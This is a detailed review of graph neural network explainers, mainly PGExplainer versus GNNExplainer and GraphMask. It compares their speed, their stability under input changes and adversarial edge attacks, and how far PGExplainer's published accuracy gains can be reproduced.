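The GNNExplainer times include its optimization, but the PGExplainer times leave out training. Luo and colleagues justify this by noting that PGExplainer works fairly well after training on only a few instances. This suggests that training is quick, but they don't report how long it took.

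The speed-ups are also smaller than the paper's analysis implies. GNNExplainer goes through the edges in each of its 100 to 300 rounds and PGExplainer only once, so PGExplainer should be 100 to 300 times faster. The speed-up reaches 100 only on the two tree datasets. Fixed costs, such as computing the embeddings, probably explain part of the difference. PGExplainer's 80 ms on BA-2motifs is harder to explain, because those graphs average 25 nodes, while the molecules average 30 and take less than 10 ms. The speed-up evidently depends on the code as well as the method. On the same molecules, Wang and colleagues measured 2.03 seconds for GNNExplainer and 0.03 for PGExplainer, a ratio of about 68 instead of 42.

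### When training pays for itself

PGExplainer saves time overall once the number of explanations exceeds

training time / (GNNExplainer's time per explanation − PGExplainer's time per explanation).

On BA-Shapes, PGExplainer generates each explanation 639.68 ms faster than GNNExplainer. If training takes 60 seconds, PGExplainer saves time overall after 94 explanations. Explaining all 400 motif nodes would take GNNExplainer 260 seconds and PGExplainer 64 seconds including training. PGExplainer would then be four times as fast, compared with 59 times when training is excluded. If training took ten minutes, PGExplainer would need 938 explanations to make up the time, which is more than the number of nodes in the graph.

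The break-even point depends on the difference between the two times, not their ratio. BA-2motifs has the smallest speed-up in the table, but 60 seconds of training would break even there after 71 explanations, the fewest of any dataset, because GNNExplainer is slowest on it. On the molecules, breaking even would take 150 explanations.

These calculations depend on an assumed training time and on the hardware. An alternative is to count optimization steps, where one step is one forward and one backward pass of the GNN on one graph. GNNExplainer needs 100 to 300 steps per explanation. PGExplainer trains for 30 epochs, so with N training graphs and K sampled masks per graph it needs 30 × N × K steps before its first explanation. After that, each explanation takes one forward pass, which is negligible here.

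With one sample per graph (K = 1), training PGExplainer on 30 graphs takes 900 steps, as many as GNNExplainer takes to produce three to nine explanations. Training on all 4,337 molecules takes 130,110 steps, enough for about 430 to 1,300 GNNExplainer explanations. Explaining every molecule therefore takes PGExplainer between a tenth and a third as many steps as GNNExplainer. But with ten samples per graph and 100 steps per GNNExplainer explanation, PGExplainer would take three times as many steps as GNNExplainer.

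The guess of 60 seconds also seems reasonable based on step counts. If GNNExplainer's 650.60 ms on BA-Shapes covers 100 steps, each step takes about 6.5 ms. Training on all 400 motif nodes with one sample each takes 12,000 steps, which would take about 78 seconds at that rate.

Training once therefore saves many steps for someone who explains thousands of predictions from one GNN. If GNNExplainer needs 100 rounds per molecule, a chemist with five molecules would save steps only by training on 16 graphs or fewer. The explainer must also be retrained whenever the GNN changes, because its inputs are the GNN's embeddings.

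Schlichtkrull and colleagues report GraphMask's training time per step rather than in total. Each step takes at most twice as long as an equivalent step with the GNN alone, so if GraphMask trains for as many steps as the GNN did, its training can take up to twice as long.

### Similar graphs

"Consistent" can mean that an explainer gives similar graphs similar masks, produces the same masks after retraining, or gives a slightly altered graph the same mask as the original. Evidence for one of these properties is often not evidence for the others.

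PGExplainer gives similar graphs similar masks largely because its design requires it to give bonds with the same surroundings the same scores. GNNExplainer, by contrast, may keep one N–O bond in one molecule and a different one in the next.

Luo and colleagues tested how many instances PGExplainer needs to learn a pattern that generalizes. They trained it on 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 30 instances, split the rest equally between validation and test sets, and measured motif recovery on the test set. With more training instances, the AUC rose and varied less between runs, but a few instances were enough for a fairly good score. This experiment isolates the benefit of training on several instances better than the comparison with GNNExplainer does, because the scoring network and the loss stay the same.

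However, the test understates how much data PGExplainer needs. Luo and colleagues used the validation set to tune the training settings. With 400 instances, a run that trains on five has nearly 200 more for validation. If they chose the settings by AUC, as seems likely, they needed to know the correct motif for each of these. The artificial datasets also repeat the same few motifs, so a pattern learned from five instances generalizes more easily than it would on varied data.

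### Retraining the explainer

A small spread in AUC between runs doesn't show that the runs produce the same masks, since two masks can rank the edges differently and still get the same score. Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared the masks directly. They trained GraphMask with five random seeds and calculated how often the resulting gates agree, using Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

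A kappa of 0 means the runs agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. For the question-answering GNN, kappa was 0.65. GraphMask keeps 27% of this GNN's edges, so two unrelated masks of that size would agree on 0.27² + 0.73² = 61% of edges. A kappa of 0.65 then corresponds to agreement on 86%. Most of these are edges that both runs drop, and an edge that one run keeps has only a 74% chance of being kept by another.

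The same calculation for all three models, assuming that every seed keeps about the same share of edges, gives:

| Model | Kappa | Edges kept | Agreement between two runs | Kept edges that another run also keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.65 | 27% | 86% | 74% |
| Role labelling, LSTM and GNN | 0.79 | 4% | 98% | 80% |
| Role labelling, GNN only | 0.74 | 16% | 93% | 78% |

Retraining GraphMask with a different seed would therefore remove between a fifth and a quarter of the edges in an explanation. For question answering, discarding a random quarter of the kept edges lowers accuracy by 3.4 points. If each run preserves the GNN's performance, a second run probably keeps other edges in place of the missing ones. Some of the edges would then be interchangeable, which you cannot tell from a single mask.

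The kappas were measured only for amortized GraphMask, so they don't show that a per-instance explainer would be less consistent. The published figures for PGExplainer conflict. On the mutagenicity data, the standard deviation of its AUC over ten runs was 0.013 in Luo and colleagues' experiments and 0.162 in Huang and colleagues'. Other researchers have also found that its results depend on the seed and the settings.

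### Small changes to the input

There is a theoretical reason to expect a trained explainer to be stable when the input changes slightly. Its weights are fixed, so its output can't jump when its inputs barely move. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, prove this for GraphMask:

‖z′ − z‖ ≤ γ ‖q′ − q‖.

Here z and z′ are the gate values for an edge before and after the change, q and q′ are the gate network's input vectors, and γ is a constant that depends on the gate network's weights. If γ is 4 and the input vectors move by 0.05, the gate value moves by at most 0.2. PGExplainer's scoring network is also a fixed function, so a similar bound should apply to it. No such bound follows for GNNExplainer, because its optimization could produce a different mask after a tiny change. The bound is of little use if γ is large or if rewiring a single edge changes the GNN's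 vectors a lot.

In self-explainable GNNs, a related type of model, changes in the surrounding graph affect scores. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that these models may produce a different mask when applied to their own masked graph.

*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, which introduced the GraphXAI benchmark, reports that PGExplainer's explanations were 35.35% less unstable than the average for the other methods, a figure that is often cited. The benchmark measures instability by altering a graph slightly, in ways that leave the GNN's behaviour nearly unchanged, and recording the largest cosine distance between the original mask and the new ones.

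This figure is hard to reproduce from the published scores. In the main table, PGExplainer has an instability of 0.217 and the other seven explainers average 0.627, which would make it 65% less unstable. More importantly, that table is about masks on nodes. PGExplainer scores edges, and on edge masks its advantage disappears. The following table sets these results beside those of Agarwal and colleagues, who rewired a few edges around a node or slightly changed its features. The two studies measure instability differently, so scores are comparable only within a row:

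| Data | Mask | Random | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | GraphMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphXAI's artificial graph | nodes | 0.920 | 0.431 | 0.217 | – |
| GraphXAI's artificial graph | edges | 1.167 | 0.995 | 1.000 | – |
| Credit defaults | edges | 0.376 | 0.375 | 0.364 | 0.036 |
| Citations between papers | edges | 0.378 | 0.376 | 0.381 | 0.125 |

A cosine distance of 1 means that two masks have nothing in common. PGExplainer's edge masks score exactly 1.000, with a standard error of 0.000, which looks more like an artefact (of empty masks, for instance) than a real measurement. Either way, the result does not support the claim that the edge masks are stable.

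The results for credit defaults and citations are easier to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues kept the top 25% of edges in each explanation. Two unrelated selections of that size differ on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of the edges on average, and random masks, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer all score almost exactly that. On these two datasets, PGExplainer's mask for a slightly altered graph differed from its mask for the original graph about as much as a random mask would have, so amortization alone does not make an explainer stable. GraphMask's masks were much more stable.

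### Deliberate attacks

Small random changes are a mild test, since someone who wants to mislead the user can choose the changes that do the most damage. Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, designed such an attack and chose PGExplainer as a target, partly because of the 35.35% result. The attacker knows the weights of both the GNN and the explainer. For each node, the attack searches for a few edges to add or remove that change the mask as much as possible while keeping the GNN's prediction the same. Like PGExplainer, it replaces the yes-or-no choice for each edge with a probability. It adjusts these probabilities by gradient ascent, then samples the changes from them.

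Li and colleagues used seven artificial graphs with known motifs. They measured accuracy as the number of motif edges that the explainer selected, divided by the number of edges that are in the motif, the selection or both. These are the averages for four of the graphs:

| Nodes | Edges | Edges changed by the attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after 15 random changes |
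|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 164 | 3.3 | 0.678 | 0.497 | 0.640 |
| 299 | 970 | 5.6 | 0.641 | 0.375 | 0.638 |
| 492 | 1,898 | 5.9 | 0.306 | 0.217 | 0.306 |
| 1,018 | 3,374 | 7.0 | 0.429 | 0.287 | 0.429 |

An attack that changed about six of 970 edges reduced PGExplainer's accuracy by more than 40%, while the predicted label changed for at most 0.2% of nodes on any graph. Running the attack for 300 steps instead of 100 increased the loss of accuracy on the 299-node graph from 0.27 to 0.36.

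The comparison with random changes overstates how much the choice of edges matters. The GNN has two layers, so only changes near a node can affect its prediction, and most of the 15 random changes fall elsewhere in the graph. Li and colleagues also rewired 16 edges at random close to each node. This reduced accuracy more than the attack did, but it also changed 16% to 27% of the predicted labels, which the attack leaves unchanged.

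It did change the GNN's confidence, however. The probability of the predicted class moved by 0.09 to 0.16 on average, whereas random changes moved it by less than 0.01 on all but the smallest graph. A GNN that has become noticeably more or less certain of a label may be relying on different edges, so part of the change in the masks could be correct.

PGExplainer's vulnerability does not seem to come from sharing a network. Li and colleagues optimized their attack against PGExplainer, but when they ran GNNExplainer on the same altered graphs, it lost more accuracy than PGExplainer on five of the six tested. On the 299-node graph, GNNExplainer's accuracy fell from 0.711 to 0.397 and PGExplainer's from 0.648 to 0.347. The accuracy of random masks also fell, from 0.170 to 0.096, so some of the loss comes from the altered graph rather than the explainers.

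The attack also casts doubt on cosine distance as a measure of stability. On six of the seven graphs, the cosine similarity between the masks before and after the attack was at least 0.97, which would normally count as very stable. Random changes lowered the similarity more than the attack did on six graphs, although they barely affected accuracy. If a mask selects 200 edges and an attack replaces five of them, the similarity is still 0.975, but those five could be most of the six edges in a house motif. GraphXAI's stability scores use the same measure, so a good score does not guarantee that the important edges stay in the mask.

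### Explaining a whole list of alarms

*Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (Nekka, Seba and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct recent comparison of speed and stability. It studies StrGNN, a GNN that flags suspicious edges in a network that changes over time. For each edge, StrGNN examines the surroundings of the two endpoints in the network's five most recent snapshots. The data consist of 59,835 messages among 1,899 users, with artificial anomalies added to the test set.

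Nekka and colleagues built an amortized explainer called X-StrGNN, which scores edges with a shared network much like PGExplainer's. Its loss also has a term that rewards masks whose removal changes the prediction. They compared it with three alternatives: a version without that kind of term, a mask optimized separately for each flagged edge, and a gradient method that multiplies each input by the output's sensitivity to it. All of them explain the same detector, whose weights stay fixed:

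| Method | Fidelity | Stability | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random masks | 0.201 | 0.002 | 0.00 ms |
| Gradient × input | 0.340 | 0.405 | 1.79 ms |
| Per-instance optimization | 0.383 | 0.538 | 177.97 ms |
| Amortized, simpler loss | 0.209 | 0.863 | 0.63 ms |
| X-StrGNN | 0.286 | 0.913 | 0.66 ms |

Fidelity here combines the removal and keep-only versions, and higher is better. Stability is the rank correlation between edge scores before and after a small change to the input.

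X-StrGNN can explain all 1,653 edges in the test set in about a second, while per-instance optimization takes nearly five minutes, about 268 times as long. An analyst could get an explanation with every alarm instead of requesting one for a few selected cases. These timings, like Luo and colleagues', exclude training.

X-StrGNN's speed advantage is smaller over the gradient method, which takes 1.79 ms per edge and needs no training or mask optimization. X-StrGNN saves only 1.13 ms per edge, so it would have to explain about 53,000 edges to make up for a 60-second training run. The gradient method also has higher average fidelity and was better at identifying which snapshot mattered most.

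X-StrGNN's clearest advantage is its stability of 0.913, compared with 0.538 for per-instance optimization. Nekka and colleagues attribute the difference to the per-instance method solving a new non-convex problem for every edge, so that a small change can lead it to another solution. However, X-StrGNN's fidelity varied more when they retrained it, with a standard deviation of 0.078 over three seeds, compared with less than 0.001 for per-instance optimization. Each trained explainer will therefore give steady answers, but their quality may differ noticeably from one training run to the next.

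This variation also makes the fidelity comparison less certain. Per-instance optimization leads X-StrGNN by only 1.2 standard deviations, and Nekka and colleagues treat any difference below two as a tie.

### Consistent but unfaithful masks

An explainer can produce consistent masks that are all wrong. Suppose it marks the nitro group in every molecule that has one, but the GNN ignores nitro groups and bases its predictions on chlorine atoms. Similar molecules get similar masks, and neither retraining nor a small change elsewhere in the molecule alters them. Tests of these three kinds of consistency would not detect the error, because they compare masks with each other without checking them against the GNN's computation.

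Although the amortized explainer with the simpler loss gives nearly the same ranking each time, the ranking is almost no help in identifying what the detector relies on. The explainer's stability is 0.863, far above that of per-instance optimization, but its fidelity is 0.209, hardly better than the 0.201 of random masks.

In other results too, the most stable explainer is not the most faithful. On the citation data, GraphMask was the most stable of the nine methods that Agarwal and colleagues tested but also the least faithful, with an unfaithfulness score of 0.586 compared with 0.431 for random edges. An explainer that dropped nearly every edge in every graph would produce this combination. In GraphXAI's main table, PGExplainer has the most stable node masks, but their unfaithfulness is 0.557, close to the 0.579 for random masks. SubgraphX, a per-instance method that searches through subgraphs,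 has the most faithful node masks, at 0.254, but its instability is more than three times PGExplainer's.

A further experiment by Nekka and colleagues suggests that some of this stability comes from the explainer itself. They replaced the detector's trained weights with random ones, left X-StrGNN's weights alone, and compared the new edge scores with the old ones. The correlation was 0.27, but it should have been near zero if the scores depended only on what the detector had learned. Nekka and colleagues expected some correlation, since the shared network keeps its own trained weights and still produces a structured ranking. A per-instance method has no such weights and has to optimize against the random detector. Part of an amortized explainer's consistency can therefore come from patterns in the explainer's own weights that don't depend on the model it explains.

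## Do PGExplainer's reported gains hold up?

Luo and colleagues claimed that PGExplainer was faster than GNNExplainer and produced more accurate masks. Later researchers got very different scores for PGExplainer on the same datasets. It still beats GNNExplainer on most of the six datasets, but GNNExplainer does better on two. Much of the variation seems to come from the GNN rather than the explainer.

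### The original comparison

Luo and colleagues measured motif recovery by AUC. They ran PGExplainer ten times on each dataset and reported the mean and standard deviation, but gave only a single figure for each of the other methods:

| Dataset | GNNExplainer | Best other competitor | PGExplainer | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.925 | 0.882 | 0.963 ± 0.011 | 4.1% |
| BA-Community | 0.836 | 0.750 | 0.945 ± 0.019 | 13.0% |
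| Tree-Cycles | 0.948 | 0.905 | 0.987 ± 0.007 | 4.1% |
| Tree-Grid | 0.875 | 0.667 | 0.907 ± 0.014 | 3.7% |
| BA-2motifs | 0.742 | 0.773 | 0.926 ± 0.021 | 24.7% |
| Mutagenicity | 0.727 | 0.783 | 0.873 ± 0.013 | 11.5% |

The other competitors are two gradient methods and one that uses the attention weights of a separately trained GNN.

The gains in the last column use different baselines. On the molecules, the 11.5% gain is over a gradient method that scored 0.783, and the gain over GNNExplainer would be 20.1%. On BA-2motifs, the headline 24.7% gain is over GNNExplainer, but a second gradient method scored higher, at 0.773, so the gain over the best competitor is 19.8%. Luo and colleagues added the second gradient method after a reviewer asked for a comparison with it, and they seem to have left the headline figure unchanged.

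The molecule test is also easier than it appears. Luo and colleagues scored only mutagenic molecules and, according to their reply to the reviewers, only those containing an NH₂ or NO₂ group. A fixed rule that gives N–H and N–O bonds the highest scores would get a nearly perfect AUC without using the GNN. Because harmless molecules are left out, the test also can't show whether PGExplainer marks the same groups when the GNN predicts no mutagenic effect. One reviewer considered the measure reasonable but probably incomplete, because less common structures can also make a molecule mutagenic.

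### What the reviewers asked

A NeurIPS reviewer of Luo and colleagues' paper asked why it used AUC when the GNNExplainer paper reports accuracy. Luo and colleagues replied that the GNNExplainer paper never formally defines "explanation accuracy" and that its code computes AUC. If so, the two papers use the same measure under different names.

The same reviewer asked why the paper gave standard deviations only for PGExplainer. Luo and colleagues answered that the other methods don't sample when they generate a subgraph. They then supplied deviations for GNNExplainer, which range from 0.001 to 0.014. The smallest gap between the two methods is 0.032, on Tree-Grid, where the deviations are 0.012 and 0.014. The original omission therefore does little to weaken the reported ranking.

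The deviations don't show how much the results would change with another GNN, which is a more important source of variation. According to the *Supplementary Material*, Luo and colleagues trained one GNN for each dataset and then applied the post-hoc methods to it. Repeating PGExplainer ten times on the same GNN therefore shows only how much the result depends on the explainer's random seed.

Three of the four reviewers considered the work reproducible. The fourth did not, because the description left out key details and the pseudocode was unclear. That reviewer also didn't open the online code, because it might have revealed who the authors were. The final summary of the reviews included a request that Luo and colleagues make sure others could reproduce the work.

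### Where GNNExplainer's scores came from

Luo and colleagues appear to have taken their scores for the older methods on the four node-classification datasets from Ying and colleagues' paper, published a year earlier. *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (2022) lists Ying and colleagues' score for GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes as 92.5%, which matches the table above. It also notes that Luo and colleagues reused the earlier paper's 88.2% for a gradient method.

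The other scores fit this pattern. Ying and colleagues report that GNNExplainer outperformed its two competitors by 17.1% on average and by up to 43.0% on Tree-Grid. Luo and colleagues' table lists the same two competitors, and the gains calculated from it match these percentages exactly. On Tree-Grid, for instance, GNNExplainer's score of 0.875 is 43.0% higher than a competitor's 0.612.

This would make the comparison less direct than it seems. If GNNExplainer's scores came from Ying and colleagues' GNNs and PGExplainer's came from newly trained ones, the two methods were explaining different networks, and a difference in AUC could be due to the GNNs. Alternatively, Luo and colleagues may have rerun GNNExplainer, as their description of the experiment implies, and matched all four published means to three decimal places.

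The problem does not affect BA-2motifs or the molecule dataset, where GNNExplainer trails PGExplainer by the most. Ying and colleagues published no AUC for graph classification, so Luo and colleagues must have run GNNExplainer on these two datasets themselves.

On the node datasets, three of the four gains are about 4%, and a change of GNN or software can easily produce a difference of that size. *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* retrained a GNN on BA-Shapes and got an AUC of 99% with PyTorch Geometric's version of GNNExplainer, higher than both GNNExplainer's published 92.5% and PGExplainer's 96.3%.

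### The 2021 replication

Lars Holdijk, Maarten Boon, Stijn Henckens and Lysander de Jong reimplemented PGExplainer in a different framework, PyTorch, and published the results in ReScience C in 2021. They found that the paper alone was not enough to recover the original results and that some settings in the original code differed from those in the paper. They also found that batch normalization, a step that rescales the numbers inside the GNN, ran in training mode during evaluation. The *Supplementary Material* lists the GNN's layers one by one but doesn't mention batch normalization, so readers could not have learned about this problem from the paper.

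PGExplainer still outperformed GNNExplainer overall. Luo and colleagues did not share the replicators' concerns about the evaluation. On the page for the original code, *PGExplainer*, flyingdoog links to the replication and thanks the researchers, but notes that they used different GNNs. The page also links to a second reproduction report on OpenReview and to several other versions of the code, including one in the software library DIG.

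The objection about the GNNs has merit. *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Spinelli, Scardapane and Uncini, 2021) uses and describes the replicators' architectures. Both the original and the replicators' versions have three graph layers and a final classification layer. The final layer receives only the third graph layer's output in the original, but it receives the outputs of all three in the replicators' version for node classification.

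For graph classification, the original GNN combines node vectors by taking the maximum in each position, while the replicators' GNN uses both the maximum and the mean. With the maximum alone, a node influences the prediction only if it has the highest value in some position. The mean gives every node some influence, including the many background nodes in BA-2motifs. The replicators' GNN may therefore depend more on background edges, which would lower an explainer's motif recovery even if its masks were faithful.

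### How batch normalization can change a score

Batch normalization subtracts a mean from each value and divides by a standard deviation. During training, it computes both from the current batch. During evaluation, it should use fixed values stored during training. If the layer stays in training mode, the result for one node depends on which other nodes are in the batch.

Suppose four nodes have the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 in one position of their vectors. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 3.54, so the third node's value is normalized to −0.28. An explainer then masks an edge at the fourth node, whose value drops from 10 to 2. If the layer uses the stored mean and standard deviation, the third node's result is still −0.28. In training mode, the mean falls to 2 and the standard deviation to 0.71, so the third node's result becomes 1.41. A ReLU function often comes next and replaces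 negative numbers with 0. The third node would then pass on 1.41 instead of 0, although nothing in its own neighbourhood has changed.

An edge can therefore alter a node's prediction even if none of its messages reach that node. PGExplainer's training loss includes this side effect, so the scoring network may learn to keep or drop edges because of it. Extracting a node's computation graph also changes the batch, so the GNN may predict something different than it did on the full graph.

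The same fault can also help the explainer. PGExplainer's fractional edge weights shrink the messages during training. If all four values in the example shrink to 60%, their mean and standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so the normalized values don't change. With the stored mean and standard deviation, the fourth node's result would fall from 1.70 to 0.57. Training mode therefore hides part of the difference between masked graphs and the graphs the GNN was trained on. Correcting the fault exposes the GNN to that difference, so PGExplainer's AUC could fall.

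### Scores in later papers

Three later papers ran PGExplainer ten times on the same six datasets. The table compares the original scores with those of Spinelli and colleagues in 2021, *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023) and Huang and colleagues in 2024. The first two also tested GNNExplainer:

| Dataset | GNNExplainer, original | 2021 | 2023 | PGExplainer, original | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
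|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.925 | 0.763 | 0.742 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 0.974 | 0.999 |
| BA-Community | 0.836 | 0.640 | 0.708 | 0.945 | 0.868 | 0.884 | 0.825 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.948 | 0.479 | 0.540 | 0.987 | 0.793 | 0.574 | 0.760 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.875 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.907 | 0.423 | 0.673 | 0.679 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.742 | 0.491 | 0.499 | 0.926 | 0.101 | 0.133 | 0.566 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.727 | 0.637 | 0.498 | 0.873 | 0.811 | 0.843 | 0.843 |

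PGExplainer's scores hold up on BA-Shapes and roughly hold up on the molecular data, but they are somewhat lower on BA-Community and far lower on the other three datasets. GNNExplainer's scores fell on every dataset in both later comparisons, often to about 0.5, the level of random guessing. Its original results have therefore been at least as hard to reproduce as PGExplainer's.

In both comparisons, PGExplainer beats GNNExplainer on the same four datasets and loses on Tree-Grid and BA-2motifs. Its lead on BA-Shapes, BA-Community and the molecules is larger than in the original paper, mostly because GNNExplainer does much worse than it did there. The two comparisons may not be independent evidence, because Spinelli and colleagues built on the replicators' code and used the settings the replicators had tuned for both explainers. Any fault in that code or those settings would affect both comparisons.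 Spinelli and colleagues also mention that the replicators could not reproduce the original result on Tree-Grid.

Beating GNNExplainer with these scores is also a modest achievement. *DAG Matters!* also reports results for DEGREE, a method that splits the GNN's output into contributions from different parts of the graph and has no explainer network to train. DEGREE scored higher than PGExplainer on every dataset except the molecules, with 0.902 against 0.574 on Tree-Cycles and 0.925 against 0.673 on Tree-Grid.

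The scores of 0.101 and 0.133 on BA-2motifs are odd in a different way, because they are far below random guessing. A score of 0.101 means that a motif edge ranks below a background edge about 90% of the time. Reversing the ranking would give 0.899, close to the original 0.926. PGExplainer had evidently learned to distinguish the motifs from the background but gave the motif edges the lower scores.

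If the AUC of 0.101 is an average over graphs, PGExplainer ranked the motifs low in both classes. Half the graphs contain houses and the other half cycles, so the score for either class can be at most about 0.2. The GNN must use the motifs to recognize at least one class, because they are the only systematic difference between the two. Even if it recognizes only houses and treats every other graph as a cycle, the masks for houses should be right, which would be enough to keep the average at 0.5 or above.

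### The same explainer on a different GNN

Spinelli and colleagues' main experiment is the best available test of how much the GNN matters. They developed MATE, a way of training GNNs to be easier to explain. At each training step, MATE does the following:

1. It picks a random node (or a whole graph, for graph classification) and fits a GNNExplainer mask for 30 rounds.
2. It holds the mask fixed and adjusts a copy of the GNN's weights for a few rounds, so that the GNN makes the right prediction from the masked graph.
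3. It tests the adjusted GNN on the ordinary classification task and uses the error to update the original weights.

The resulting GNN has the same architecture as an ordinary one and is about as accurate. Spinelli and colleagues then applied the explainers to both kinds of GNN:

| Dataset | PGExplainer, ordinary GNN | PGExplainer, MATE | GNNExplainer, ordinary GNN | GNNExplainer, MATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
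| BA-Shapes | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.851 |
| BA-Community | 0.868 | 0.910 | 0.640 | 0.688 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.793 | 0.870 | 0.479 | 0.523 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.423 | 0.853 | 0.668 | 0.628 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.101 | 0.963 | 0.491 | 0.500 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.811 | 0.873 | 0.637 | 0.680 |

On BA-2motifs, both GNNs classified 99% of the test graphs correctly, but PGExplainer's AUC was 0.101 for one and 0.963 for the other. With MATE, PGExplainer beats GNNExplainer on all six datasets, and most of its scores are close to those in the original paper. Luo and colleagues' results are therefore attainable with a suitable GNN, and the two failures do not show that PGExplainer cannot find those motifs.

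A likely reason for the improvement is that MATE trains the GNN on masked graphs, which an ordinary GNN may respond to in misleading ways. But like Luo and colleagues' joint training, MATE can't help someone who needs to explain an existing GNN.

A weak GNN doesn't explain the low scores. On Tree-Grid, Spinelli and colleagues' ordinary GNN classified 98% of the test nodes correctly, compared with 94% for Luo and colleagues' GNN, but PGExplainer's AUC was less than half what Luo and colleagues reported. On BA-Community, test accuracy was 73%, compared with 93% in the original, but the AUC fell much less, from 0.945 to 0.868.

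Luo and colleagues' own 2024 experiment with a standard GCN, which lowered both explainers' scores, points in the same direction.

### Seeds and tuning

Spinelli and colleagues' results also suggest that published standard deviations are too small. They report PGExplainer's AUC on Tree-Cycles for two series of MATE settings, both of which include 30 rounds of mask fitting with three of adjustment. For that combination, one series gives 0.870 ± 0.011 and the other 0.900 ± 0.006, each averaged over ten runs. The gap is about three to five times the reported deviations. The ten runs repeat only the explanation step, so a retrained GNN could account for the difference.

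Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogicXGNN*, had similar trouble when they tested GLGExplainer, which groups PGExplainer's masks into concepts and combines these into logical rules. GLGExplainer's public code relied on precomputed PGExplainer masks and didn't include the code to generate them, so they ran the original PGExplainer code and had to tune its settings. They found that the quality of both methods' explanations was highly sensitive to the settings and the random seed. GLGExplainer's developers told them they had also struggled to reproduce results consistently, and blamed "high stochasticity" in training.

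Geng and colleagues measured how consistent the final explanations were across runs. On the mutagenicity data, GLGExplainer scored 40% and their own method scored 66.7%. These figures are weak evidence about PGExplainer because the seeds also changed the GNN's training, GLGExplainer adds its own clustering and rule learning, and Geng and colleagues were testing a competitor. When they measured GLGExplainer's average fidelity as its developers had, they got a value close to the published one, so an average can be reproducible even when individual explanations are not.

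There are hints of the same sensitivity in the original experiments. When Luo and colleagues varied the weights of the size and entropy penalties, the AUC on BA-Shapes hardly changed. But the scale of their plots for BA-Community and Tree-Cycles starts at 0.4, which suggests that some settings scored around that level. Tuning the settings on validation data also raised some of their results above those in the main comparison.

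### What the AUC counts as correct

Differences in scoring could explain some of the disagreement between papers. Luo and colleagues count edges inside motifs as positives, but in BA-Shapes a node's computation graph may contain several houses, only one of which determines the node's label. *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* reports an average of about 739 edges per computation graph, counting both directions, while a house has only 12.

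Suppose a computation graph has 740 edges, with 12 in the node's own house and 108 in nine other houses. An explainer gives every house edge a score of 1 and all other edges 0. If all houses count as correct, its AUC is 1. If only the node's own house counts, the other 108 house edges tie with the 12 correct ones and the AUC drops to 0.93. This difference of 0.07, for the same mask, is larger than the gains of about 0.04 that Luo and colleagues report on three of the node datasets.

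AUC can also be high before the GNN has learned much. *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* tested explainers on copies of a GNN saved during its training on BA-Shapes. PGExplainer and GNNExplainer without a cut-off already had quite high AUC on the earliest copies, while the scores of gradient methods followed the GNN's accuracy more closely. A high AUC on this dataset is therefore poor evidence that the mask reflects what the GNN has learned.

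### What the software libraries compute

Many people run a library's version of these methods instead of the original code. Differences between the versions can affect results more than the learning rate does.

PyTorch Geometric can explain either a model, where the target is the model's own prediction, or a "phenomenon", where the target is a label that the user supplies. Its PGExplainer supports only the second option. If the user supplies the dataset's labels, the explainer is trained to find edges that make the GNN predict the true class, even when the GNN predicted a different one. With a GNN that classifies about 87% of molecules correctly, as Luo and colleagues' did, about one mask in eight would explain a prediction that the GNN did not make. Users can avoid this by supplying the GNN's predictions as the labels, but the target is still a single class, as in DGL's version, rather than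 the full set of probabilities.

PyTorch Geometric's GraphMask departs further from the original. It trains its gates anew for each explanation, so it is not an amortized explainer. The gate network still applies the same weights to all edges in a graph, but it learns from that graph alone, so it can drop edges that the GNN used, as in the star-graph example. This version lacks both the speed of the original GraphMask and its protection against hindsight bias, so poor results from it would be weak evidence about the original.

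Reused code can also contain errors. *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* had to fix several bugs in the replicators' version of PGExplainer, which failed on some unusual inputs. Spinelli and colleagues had based their code on the same version a year earlier.

### Which causes and claims have the best support?

Of the suspected causes, the choice of GNN has the strongest and most direct evidence. Spinelli and colleagues kept the data, the architecture and the explainer's settings the same and varied only how they trained the GNN. The AUC changed by 0.86 on BA-2motifs and 0.43 on Tree-Grid.

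Differences in code may also explain some of the variation in reported scores. GNNExplainer's AUC on BA-Shapes is 0.763 in Spinelli and colleagues' experiment and 0.99 in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*. Both used three-layer GNNs that pass the outputs of all layers to the final one, so the architecture is unlikely to explain the gap. But the two GNNs were trained separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the code. The batch normalization fault is a documented difference with a clear mechanism, but the later scores don't separate its effect from that of the new GNNs.

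PGExplainer's sensitivity to tuning and seeds is well documented, though mostly in researchers' descriptions rather than in experiments that vary one setting at a time. The reporting problems are the easiest to verify because they can be checked against the published tables. They reduce the largest gain from 24.7% to 19.8% and make the small gains on the node datasets uncertain, but they explain little of the disagreement between papers. The evidence that scoring rules caused the discrepancies is the weakest, because the papers describe their rules in too little detail to compare them. The choice of AUC affects what a high score means more than it explains the discrepancies.

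Luo and colleagues' claim that PGExplainer gives the best results in every case does not hold on Tree-Grid or BA-2motifs with ordinary GNNs. The headline gain came from BA-2motifs. On Tree-Cycles, PGExplainer still beats GNNExplainer, but neither method comes near its originally reported score.

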